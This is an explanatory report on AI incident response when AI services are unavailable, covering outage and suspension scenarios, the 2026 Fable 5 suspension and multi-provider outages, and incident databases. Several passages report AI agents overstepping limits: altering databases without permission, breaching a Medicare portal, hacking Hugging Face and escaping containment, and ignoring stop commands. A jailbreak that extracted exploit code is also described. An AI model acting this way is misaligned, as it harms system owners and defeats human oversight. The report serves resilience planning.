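# AI incident response that works when AI tools are unavailable

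## What it means for an AI provider to go offline

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and offers access to it, paid or free. Individuals usually use the model through a chat assistant. Organisations more often use it through an API, which lets their own software send text to the model and get text back. A provider that also develops frontier models, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, is a lab. An organisation whose own work or product relies on the model is a customer.

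An AI provider can go offline through an outage or a suspension. An outage is an unplanned loss of service for technical reasons. A suspension is a deliberate withdrawal of service, either by the provider's choice or on a government's order. Both happened in 2026, including the suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. A suspension may follow an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm through failure, misuse or unintended action. Incident response is the work of stopping the harm, finding the cause, warning the people affected and restoring service safely, and much of it is now done with AI.

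### The first hour

In an invented case, a lab stops its main model at 9:10 on a weekday morning because agents built on it (programs that let a model act on its own as well as answer) have been changing records in customers' databases without permission. The lab's engineers open their incident channel and, out of habit, ask the assistant to read the logs, but it runs on the model they have just stopped. A hospital uses the same model to summarise notes and translate for patients. Its IT manager asks the help tool which wards depend on the model and gets an error. A duty officer at the regulator pastes the lab's long technical notice into an assistant for a plain summary, but the agency bought that assistant from the same lab, so it fails too. By ten o'clock nobody has told the hospital whether its records changed.

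The hospital and regulator examples are hypothetical, but the engineers' example closely resembles a real one. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes a 10 p.m. message about roughly 44 tests that had stopped running on a new service. He would once have spent an hour on it, but this time he asked Claude, which traced the gap to a software switch turned on that morning. His colleague Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Claude reliable, must "fix Claude without Claude when it goes down", according to his conference biography. Engineers call it a circular dependency when the tool needed to repair a failed system relies on that same system.

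It is harder to know how deeply other workplaces depend on these tools. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) points out that most studies observe people while the model is available. For that study, knowledge workers instead kept diaries through four days without one, but those conditions are very different from the first hour of an outage at a hospital.

### Four situations that need different plans

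**One model is suspended while others run.** The provider's website, accounts and other models still work, so customers can move to a fallback, a substitute prepared in advance, which can be another model, fixed rules or people. Models from one lab may share training data, safety filters and the software that lets them act, so another model from the same lab may have the same fault. A safer replacement is a known-good version, an earlier version of the model with evidence that it lacks the fault. Labs do stop their own systems when agents misbehave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI temporarily halted some training after agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet.

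**A whole provider is down.** All of the provider's models fail, along with any product that relies on them, even if its users don't know that it does. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic had errors across several platforms. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, describes developers having trouble with the coding tool Claude Code while companies' own systems got server errors from the API. The cause can also lie outside the provider. In November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many other companies, disrupted ChatGPT. Rival models remain usable, but only for a customer that already has an account, tested instructions and permission to send its data there, which a hospital is unlikely to arrange within an hour.

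**Several providers are down together.** Responders then lose the rival they would have switched to as well as their usual provider. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted at the time that outages are common but losing all three at once is unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the details. A routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool from 7:43 to 8:17 Pacific time. Anthropic's problems, which it attributed to infrastructure, ended by 9:16. Some Grok services were out for about three and a half hours, and Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, confirmed a failure at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to affected "compute partners".

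That apology raises the possibility of a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent systems at once. No public information had confirmed one when Xinhua published its report. The cause hardly mattered that morning to a customer whose whole plan was to switch from Claude to ChatGPT. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that dependence on a few model suppliers, and on even fewer infrastructure suppliers, is a risk that no single firm can see from its own position. A model on the customer's own hardware, fixed rules, and people who still know how to do the job by hand remain usable because they need none of these suppliers.

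**A model still runs but cannot be trusted.** The model answers requests on time, but some of its answers are wrong. Shelby calls this silent degradation. In his example, a model that scores loan applications becomes less accurate as the lender's customers change, while every measure of availability stays normal. He proposes setting a limit on error beforehand and treating a model that exceeds it as failed.

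Anthropic had a similar problem when three overlapping bugs degraded Claude's responses. In its September 2025 account, which Simon Willison quotes in his blog post *Anthropic*, the company admitted that "the evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which hid the problem, and privacy controls limited when engineers could look at the conversations they needed to reproduce it.

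This is probably the hardest of the four to manage, because someone has to decide to stop a service that appears healthy. The logs, accounts and machines remain usable, but the model's answers do not, including any about what went wrong with it. Work that customers did with the model before anyone noticed the problem may also need checking.

### Who needs to know what

No single party sees the whole event. In the invented case, the lab knows why it stopped the model and the hospital knows which patients might be at risk, but neither can work out alone what the other knows. The table lists what each party is likely to see first and what it has to get from others within hours.

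| Party | What it sees first | What it must learn from others |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | What it stopped, when, and the suspected fault | From customers, what harm they see; from the cloud host, whether machines failed and logs survive; from the cyber agency, whether an attacker is involved |
| Cloud host, whose data centres run the model | Faults across its machines and the companies using them | From the lab, whether the stop is deliberate, so that automatic restarts do not bring the model back, and which machines to leave untouched as evidence |
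| Customer | Failed tasks, odd outputs, people affected | From the lab, whether this is an outage or a suspension, how long it may last, and from what date earlier outputs are suspect |
| Regulator, which enforces the law on AI or on the customer's sector | Legal notices and complaints from several firms | From the lab, what happened and who has authority there; from customers, which essential services are failing |
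| National cyber agency, such as CISA in the United States | Signs of attack across many organisations | From the lab and cloud host, technical traces, and whether agents are still active outside the lab |
| Public | Errors, rumours, news reports | From the lab and the authorities, which services to stop using, which earlier answers to doubt, and when the next update comes |

A lab has to receive information as well as send it, or it will miss the reports that show how far the harm has spread. Microsoft warns in a post on AI incident response that an organisation without the right monitoring may first hear of an incident from social media or customer complaints.

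The messages also differ in kind. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) separates coordination among the people handling an incident from formal notification of those affected, public statements, and the mostly voluntary sharing of threat information. A careful legal notice may satisfy the regulator without telling the hospital's IT manager what to switch off.

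### The response cycle, and where AI does the work

That guide, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-61 Revision 3, is a standard reference for responding to cybersecurity incidents. Its 2012 predecessor presented response as a cycle with lessons at the end, when most incidents were over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues divide the work into six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and recommend sharing lessons as soon as anyone learns them.

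NIST's definition of an incident fits AI well but not completely. It centres on threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and on breaches of law or security policy, so it may not cover a model that gives dangerous medical advice when no attacker is involved. Microsoft makes much the same point about the usual incident categories, and advises adding new ones so that such cases are not filed under "other".

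To prepare for an incident, an organisation decides who may shut down what. Nelson and colleagues want that authority written into policy, and note that the decision to stop a critical service may belong to senior leadership. The organisation also chooses an out-of-band channel, one that shares no essential component with the failed or suspect system. A PACE plan ranks four channels for one purpose as primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. For each process, the organisation sets a recovery time objective, the longest the process may be down before the harm becomes unacceptable. It can then test these arrangements in a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based rehearsal in which participants decide how to act as a scenario unfolds. AI help does little harm at this stage, so long as people check the plan and can still open it when the AI is unavailable.

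*Detect.* Staff notice something odd, work out what it is, and decide whether to declare an incident. AI is well established at this stage. Microsoft uses it to spot anomalous outputs as they occur and to examine more of them than any human team could. Palcuie rates language models as superhuman at reading logs and traces but much weaker at telling a cause from a coincidence. Nelson and colleagues also expect software to filter events down to something a person can read, but that software need not be a language model. For example, an alarm that fires when errors pass a fixed number still works when every AI assistant is switched off.

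*Containment* aims to stop the harm from spreading, and the lasting fix comes later. Microsoft advises starting before the investigation is finished, under an incident commander. This is the one person with authority over the response at a given moment, who need not be the top technical expert. In the first hour, Microsoft's responders block known bad inputs, add filters or restrict access. Over the next day, they widen the search to thousands of related items. Microsoft considers automation essential for this step because manual review cannot keep up.

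Researchers want AI to handle more of incident response. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes Nissist, which suggests mitigation steps for incidents at large cloud companies, and IRCopilot, which divides a response among four components built on language models. Nelson and colleagues say handlers should still be able to choose and carry out containment themselves, whatever the automation does.

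In the invented case, the lab contained its side of the incident at 9:10, but the hospital has barely started its response. It still has to cut off anything the agents could reach and preserve the evidence. For critical infrastructure, *SoK* (2026) lists the model, prompts, outputs, tool permissions and decision authority among the things responders must examine. Server logs alone would leave out much of this evidence.

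In the recovery phase, staff restore systems, check that the restored versions are sound, and declare the incident over when it meets criteria they set earlier. Checking a model is harder than usual because the same prompt can produce different answers at different times. Microsoft therefore relies on sustained testing and a watch period after each fix. AI can read test outputs in bulk, but a lab learns little if it uses the repaired model to grade its own outputs.

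To learn from an incident, people record what happened and change the plan. Microsoft uses AI to condense incident discussions so that responders can spend their time deciding rather than reading. This is helpful, but responders can do without it fairly easily. Nelson and colleagues list a paper logbook among the acceptable ways to keep the record.

Losing AI should therefore hurt most in the highest-volume work, which is watching outputs and finding every affected item. It should hurt less in command and in judging causes, where the tools were never very dependable. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) reports that in cyber response these tools lose information given earlier and state falsehoods with confidence. Security analysts interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said they do not always check a model's output, partly because of time pressure, and one feared that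 a wrong answer could leave attackers active in the network. The claim that some tasks would suffer more than others is an inference, and much of the evidence on what AI adds comes from companies that sell it and describes periods when it was working.

### What would count as coordination

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses states' readiness by checking whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have explicit arrangements for working together, whether they have run exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and whether they review incidents afterwards. These criteria are sensible, but a country could meet all of them and still have a duty officer who can't reach anyone by phone.

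*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) offers some sign that the field regards the job as unfinished. It drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Among their priorities, sharing information about threats and incidents came second by importance, and response playbooks came third by cost-effectiveness. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, and RAND had independent reviewers check for any resulting bias.

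A stricter test is whether labs, customers and regulators can get the results they need with their AI tools switched off. They have to be able to reach the right people, including the lab's incident commander, someone at the hospital who can disconnect a system, and a regulator with the power to act. They also need a shared account of the facts. Most of the facts will be missing early on, so the account should separate what they know from what they suspect. Each decision has to come from someone entitled to make it, which is difficult because the lab's incident commander has no authority over hospital staff. Nelson and colleagues observe that organisations handling a shared attack are usually peers without authority over one another. All of this has to happen in time, and each party has a different deadline. The lab may be content to restore its model on Thursday, while a ward that cannot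 tell whether someone has altered its medication records may have only until the next drug round.

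## When AI services were lost in 2026

In the invented case, a lab stops its main model because agents built on it have done damage. Among the best-documented losses of AI service in 2026, the closest to this was the suspension of two Anthropic models in June, but a government ordered it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The rest were outages, the largest on September 3. Status pages and customers' own logs show fairly well how long people waited to hear what had happened in the June suspension and the September outages.

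### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two versions of one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the general public, with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Most of the timeline comes from two Anthropic posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

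- **June 9:** Anthropic released both models.
- **June 12, 1pm:** The government telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
- **June 12, 5:21pm:** Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign-national staff.
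- **June 12, evening:** Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.
- **June 26:** The government approved the return of Mythos to a set of US organisations.
- **June 30:** The government lifted the controls on both models.
- **July 1:** Anthropic restored access.

The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models, with financial and civil penalties for failing to comply. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

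The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, Anthropic had only spoken evidence of this from the government and a report it believed was the basis of the order.

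Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to a June 18 article in Fortune (2026). Anthropic later tested at least eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and every one could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but it published the result and named the models, while the officials in these reports spoke anonymously. Neither side has described anyone being harmed by the technique. On the public evidence, the government suspended the model over what it might help someone do, and the event was not an AI incident like the one in the invented case.

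The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026), in a June 14 article, that it had received no previous communication of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a pause without naming a threat. The government could reach the lab quickly by phone and by letter, but its instruction included almost no facts. Anthropic could therefore tell its customers that the models would become unavailable, but had to guess at much of the reason.

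The clause on staff would matter in any incident response, because a lab looking for a fault needs its own people to run the model. As written, the order barred every foreign national on the lab's staff from doing so, whatever their role in the investigation.

### How much notice customers had

Pivot Point Security (2026), a security consultancy, put the notice at roughly 90 minutes. That matches the time allowed by the ultimatum, which was given to Anthropic, not to customers, at 1pm. Both models were still working when it expired at 2:30pm. The consultancy's post, dated July 6, also describes the suspension as thirteen days old with no end in sight, but access had returned on July 1.

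Better evidence comes from people who were using the model that night. Anthropic's status page carried a notice at 8:50pm, and IsDown, a service that tracks status pages, kept a copy in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). The programmer and blogger Simon Willison could still use Fable at 9:01pm. His *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) includes the log of a script that called the model through the API about once a minute. The last successful call finished just before 9:58pm, and the next one failed at 9:59pm.

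An API customer who saw the status notice as soon as it appeared had about 69 minutes before losing access. That delay was accidental. Anthropic promised no notice period and said in its statement that it had to disable the models "abruptly". The notice was in the past tense ("We've suspended access"), so readers could not have known they had an hour left to finish a job or save work. Willison's log covers only one account, and others may have lost access earlier.

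Customers who reached the model through another company depended on that company to pass the news along. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which resells Claude through its cloud, posted at 9:26pm that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) added a note dated June 12 to its launch announcement, saying that Fable was gone from its coding assistant Copilot and listing Claude models that still worked. Netlify, a web-hosting company whose AI Gateway forwards customers' requests to models, posted at 4:25 the next morning, almost six and a half hours after Willison's access ended. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) preserves that notice and shows that Netlify marked it "resolved" on June 15. The model stayed unavailable for another 16 days, so a customer relying on that label would have wrongly concluded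 that it was back.

Anthropic did better with the content of its messages. Its notice to developers, as summarised in FeedBagel's *Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5 access following US government directive*, explained what would happen so that people knew what to do. New sessions in Claude products would run on another model, sessions already using Fable would stop with an error, and customers who had built Fable into their own software would have to change that software.

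The error message also helped. Willison's failed call returned instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8 and a link to Anthropic's statement, so even someone who had never looked at the status page could find the explanation, though somebody still had to read the message late on a Friday evening. The error also had the code 404, which normally means that the thing requested does not exist. Software that retries after a temporary fault may treat a 404 as permanent and stop.

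IsDown's copies list both the Anthropic and AWS notices as "minor". That label may be reasonable when most models still work, but a company that sends only major alerts to its on-call staff would not have alerted them to the complete loss of the model it used.

### What customers lost, and what came back

The first-hand accounts come mostly from developers and writers. Rezvani (2026), in *Fable 5 / Anthropic and US Gorvernment*, describes the order cutting off foreign nationals mid-session. The newsletter Confluence (2026) had published a piece written entirely by Fable that week, and by Friday night its team could no longer use the model. Willison switched to Opus 4.8, which found several promising solutions to a database problem he gave it. Pivot Point Security says finance and healthcare companies found their systems broken, but it names none of them.

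Timing probably explains much of why the damage was light. Twimbit, a research firm, points out that Fable had been available for three days and that most companies had built nothing serious on it. GitHub had also left Fable off by default for business customers, so their administrators had to turn it on. Losing a model would have been much harder for a hospital that had used it for a year.

Switching to Opus 4.8 was easy because the same lab ran it and customers already had access, but it gave them little protection against further outages. IsDown's status log (2026) shows elevated errors on Opus 4.8 from 10:03pm, four minutes after Willison lost Fable. Displaced users may have overloaded it, but the log doesn't include a cause, and Opus 4.8 had also had errors on June 8, before Fable was released. *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that several Claude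 models returned elevated errors across the chat app, the API and the coding tool on June 23, while Fable was still suspended. Customers who had moved to another Claude model were therefore exposed to an outage on top of the suspension.

Nobody could tell customers how long the outage would last. On June 12 an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, possibly within "the next few weeks". On June 18 an Anthropic executive, Chris Ciauri, said he was very confident that the models would return "in the coming days", according to Cyrus' *When is Fable coming back?* (2026). Fable came back 13 days later. The official's vaguer estimate was more accurate, and a customer who had put off setting up a substitute because of Ciauri's would have lost almost two more weeks.

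Anthropic announced that its own products and API would return on July 1. For AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, it said only that it would restore access "as quickly as possible". Access through AWS partly returned on July 1 as well. The Japanese consultancy Classmethod tested it that day on Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several companies. According to the Japanese original of Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), requests sent through the US route worked. The global route existed, but the testers could not get a successful answer through it, and another AWS entry point returned a 404 error. GitHub also announced on July 1 that Fable was back in Copilot, in a post reproduced by TraeAI (2026). A customer who heard that access had returned would still have had to test the route its own software used.

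The restored service also behaved differently. Anthropic had added a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and sent whatever it blocked to Opus 4.8. Companies that had tested their products on the June 9 version therefore had good reason to test them again. Many subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable until July 7, and had to buy credits after that. Anthropic also announced two measures that would have been useful on June 12: it proposed criteria for rating the severity of jailbreaks and promised to share information with the government faster.

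This was a mild case of one model being suspended while others kept running, because the provider itself could name a working substitute. A customer with no second supplier could get through it, but that is little evidence of how the same customer would manage if the whole provider stopped.

### Three providers in one morning

On September 3, outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped, so the services people might have switched to also failed. The outages started at different times, and the order matters for anyone who planned to switch. The table takes its start times from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, which uses the providers' status pages. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) adds when each provider applied a fix or closed its incident. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*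 (Ticong, 2026) gives a total of 3 hours 37 minutes for Grok, based on Grok's own record. The table also lists the reported cause of each outage.

| Service | Trouble began (Eastern) | Trouble ended | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 9:23am | 12:16pm | An "infrastructure issue", with no details |
| Grok | 9:30am | About 1:07pm | An outage at the Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 10:43am | Fix applied 11:17am; incident closed 12:55pm | A routing error, according to Xinhua; OpenAI had not explained the underlying fault |

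By these times, all three were clearly failing together for only 34 minutes, from 10:43 to 11:17. The overlap is 93 minutes if counted until Anthropic closed its main incident, since OpenAI still had an incident open then. A customer who lost Claude at 9:23 and could switch to ChatGPT at once would have had about 80 minutes of normal service before ChatGPT failed too, and could probably have returned to it soon after 11:17. A customer who needed 90 minutes to switch would have arrived during ChatGPT's outage. The times are approximate, and recovery was patchy. At 11:49am most Claude models were back but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were not, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026).

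OpenAI listed fifteen parts of ChatGPT and four of Codex as affected by the outages. Claude's web app, API and coding tool all had errors, as did Grok's website, mobile apps and API. Someone chatting loses a single answer when a request fails, but Tauschek points out that a long-running agent may lose minutes of work and leave its changes half made, which somebody then has to find and either finish or undo.

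People also complained about Google's Gemini, and those complaints show how easily an unconfirmed failure gets into the record. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, lists Gemini among the services that failed and describes the disruptions as "confirmed by the companies". CircleID found no acknowledgement from Google and no matching event in Google's service history. Outside monitoring did detect Gemini API failures between about 10:45 and 11:15am. ChatGPT was failing at almost exactly the same time, so people leaving it may have overloaded Gemini, though a fault shared by both companies would fit the times equally well.

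It is also unclear whether the morning's failures were connected. Microsoft Azure, AWS and Cloudflare listed no major incidents on their public status pages, so a failure at one of those companies is an unlikely explanation, but a shared supplier without a public status page could have failed. Tauschek suggests that customers and their software may have shifted traffic from one provider to the next and strained it. ChatGPT failed last, which is consistent with that suggestion, but the routing error that Xinhua reported would be a different explanation, and OpenAI had not published its own. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Grok's owner did not name the partners that also lost service. Those names would help show whether the Grok and Claude failures were related. Claude's errors began about seven minutes before Grok's,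 but start times on status pages are too rough to rule out a link.

A full post-mortem, which a company writes once it understands a failure, would answer more of this than a status page can. OpenAI published one for a different outage, in which ChatGPT's website was unavailable for about 40 minutes. In it, OpenAI identifies the configuration change that sent too much traffic to too few machines, admits that existing safeguards did not prevent this, and gives the minute when engineers reversed the change. When Tauschek wrote about September 3, no provider had explained its failure in that much detail.

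Duke IT's *AI* (2026) records the same morning from a customer's side. At 11:11am, Duke University's IT department told staff and students that OpenAI's services were failing everywhere, that the fault was not Duke's, and that there was no estimated repair time. It added Claude to the notice at 11:29, about two hours after Claude's errors had begun. Anyone who switched to Claude after the first notice would have found it broken too. Duke announced at 12:34 that Claude was back, 18 minutes after Anthropic closed its incident, and gave the final all-clear for OpenAI's services at 2:33pm.

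Duke's notices were clear and accurate, but each covered only one supplier, and people looking for a substitute needed to know the status of all of them. Duke directed questions to its service desk and an outage channel on Microsoft Teams, so it could reach people without relying on ChatGPT or Claude.

Ordinary outages are common enough to give customers regular practice at working without AI services. Over 90 days, OpenAI reported 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for its chat site. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* converts these figures to about 8 and 13 hours of lost service.

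### Two weaker reports, April 20 and June 1

Pivot Point Security also says that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini went down at roughly the same time on April 20, and calls this proof that the obvious substitutes can fail together. It gives no source. EVLN News, an anonymous site, puts the start at 15:46 UTC (11:46am Eastern) in *Major AI Services Go Dark* (2026) and attributes its account of the effects to "initial reports". The overlap should carry little weight in a plan until somebody checks it against the three companies' own incident records, particularly for Gemini, given how the September reports turned out. There is far better evidence from September 3 that several providers can fail together.

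The other report concerns Microsoft Copilot, where a failure in authentication, the step that checks who a user is, is said to have locked users out on June 1. Without Microsoft's account of the cause, or figures for how long the failure lasted and how many people it affected, the event is weak evidence. It still points to a different kind of weakness, in which a model runs perfectly but nobody can sign in to it. For the people locked out, that is close to having a whole provider down. It could also disrupt the response, since organisations commonly use one Microsoft sign-in for Copilot, email and Teams. The same fault could then block both the AI service and an outage channel like Duke's that was meant to report on it.

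### A severe model failure remains untested

No provider in these events had to stop all service because its model had failed badly, so the events cannot show whether a lab could investigate such a failure without its own AI. In June, Anthropic still had Opus 4.8 and its other models, and could run the disputed technique on them for comparison. In September, the three companies lost service for a few hours, and nobody had reason to think the models would be unsafe to consult afterward.

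The events also provide almost no evidence about tracing harm. The June dispute was about what a user could get out of Fable, so customers did not have to search three days of its work for wrong answers or altered records. The hospital in the invented case would have to do that search, and would need the lab to tell it which dates and tasks to check. No lab had to send such a message in any of these events.

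It is also hard to predict reliably how long a restart would take. Fable was unavailable for almost 19 days because of one contested technique, and its return required a new classifier and the government's agreement. A worse fault might take longer to fix and verify, but it might take less time if the lab had a known-good version ready and the authorities trusted it.

In June, the government made the decision, and the lab spent the evening trying to find out why. After a severe failure, by contrast, the lab would probably know first. Regulators, cyber agencies and customers would all ask it for facts at once, some of them trying to use tools that had stopped working along with the model.

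## What AI incident databases record about response

The events of 2026 offer little guidance for a severe model failure. The public databases of AI incidents hold thousands of entries and describe harms fairly well, but they have very little on five things a planner needs to know about each incident: how long the fault went unnoticed, whom the lab told and when, what the lab switched off, what people used instead, and how long recovery took. This is partly because of how events get into the databases.

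### The four main collections

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID, *Contact and Follow*). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system played a part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or company disclosure. An editor then attaches the report to an existing incident or opens a new one.

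The AI Incident Database (AIID) held just over 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Its incident numbers have since reached at least 1783, according to its *Large language model developers* page. Each record has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, the alleged developer and deployer, the parties harmed, the systems involved and an optional editor's note.

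The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost entirely automatic. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. Software collects AI stories from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards stories that look irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, where an AI system led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and labels from three of the articles and checks whether the monitor already has the event.

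The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, up from about 14,557 in late April, or roughly 17 new entries a day. Its methodology page gives two averages, about 10 a day and about 30, and does not explain the difference.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds labels to AIID's incidents, so it largely shares AIID's inclusion rule and size. According to a post on the AI Incident Database blog, Simon Mylius built the classification tool, which calls a language model twice for each incident. The labels cover the type of risk, whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, and whether the harm came before or after deployment, but none covers the response.

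AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which Charlie Pownall founded in 2019, can include public disputes about a system even if nobody has documented a harm. Its editors work from published sources and outside submissions, and they record details such as the sector, country, developer, deployer, technology and type of harm. Its wider scope makes it useful for finding cases that AIID would leave out, but a planner would still have to consult the original sources to learn about the response.

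### What the fields contain

AIM has no field for any of the planner's five questions, and the fields it does have are often blank. Of the sixteen newest entries in mid-September, all listed an industry, twelve a type of harm, eleven the people affected and only six the business function involved. Facts about the response appear only if the model included them in the summary. The model writes that summary when the entry is first added, usually within days of the event, so an account of a long recovery would come too late to be included.

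The AI Incident Database (AIID) has more room for this information. Editors can attach a response to an incident, and Atherton and McGregor's response categories include containment, such as suspending a system, as well as correction, investigation and redress. Editors can also put a dated timeline in the editor's note, which can show how long a response took. Incident 1228, a privacy breach involving ChatGPT and applicants to a housing programme in New South Wales, is dated March 12, 2025. According to the editor's note, the state agency disclosed the breach, notified the privacy commissioner and restricted staff use of unauthorised AI tools on October 6, almost seven months later.

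These notes are always optional, and neither AIID nor the OECD appears to publish figures on how often its records contain answers to questions like these. A very small sample suggests that they don't often. AIID's *Government of Australia* page summarises four incidents affecting that government. Two of the summaries mention some response but don't date it, though the full records may contain more.

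Many entries also concern events in which a lab had nothing to switch off. Of the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 27 under scams, impersonation and fraud, and only 11 under agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse. An incident's title can mention the response when that is the most striking part of the story. One title records that the Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended a robotaxi service after a vehicle struck two pedestrians. Another describes an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite commands to stop, but it omits what finally stopped the agent, which a planner would want to know.

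### Two linked breaches, coded by hand

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found this in mid-August while reviewing earlier activity after one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The table codes two summaries against the planner's questions: AIID's summary of the Medicare breach and AIM's summary of the Hugging Face breach, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026).

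| Question | AIID on the Medicare breach | AIM on the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the breach go unnoticed? | Date of the breach, but not of its discovery | "Days", with no discovery date |
| Whom did the lab tell, and when? | The Australian government, with no date | Mentions the FBI's involvement, but not who contacted it or when |
| What did the lab switch off? | Nothing recorded | Nothing recorded |
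| What did people use instead? | Nothing recorded | Nothing recorded |
| How long did recovery take? | Nothing recorded | Dates of the attack, July 11 to 13, but not of recovery |

The second answer in the AIID column matters more than the blanks because it is accurate but could badly mislead. Someone coding the record would probably enter "authorities notified: yes" and nothing more. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, gives the dates. OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible, on September 10, 84 days after the breach. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email on September 11. Services Australia told the country's national cyber agency on September 15 and first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22.

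The delay had at least three parts. OpenAI took about two months to notice, then almost four weeks to tell anyone in the government, and the agency took another twelve days to ask for more information. Better monitoring would address the first delay, a rule about preliminary notices the second, and a contact who can act on such a notice the third. A single notification date would help, but it still wouldn't show most of these delays.

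The AI Incident Database (AIID) publishes a chart of "reporting lag", listed on its *Apps and Summaries* page. The chart measures the time from an incident to the first published report, which is easy to mistake for the time to detection. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) covered the breach on September 24, about fourteen weeks after it happened and more than a month after OpenAI learned of it.

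### Why the counts are not rates

The Hugging Face breach appears in at least eight AIM entries dated between July 23 and September 6, so anyone counting entries would count it several times. Some of these entries also cover other events. OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026) is mainly about a bill that followed the breach, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) adds the takeover of a programming site.

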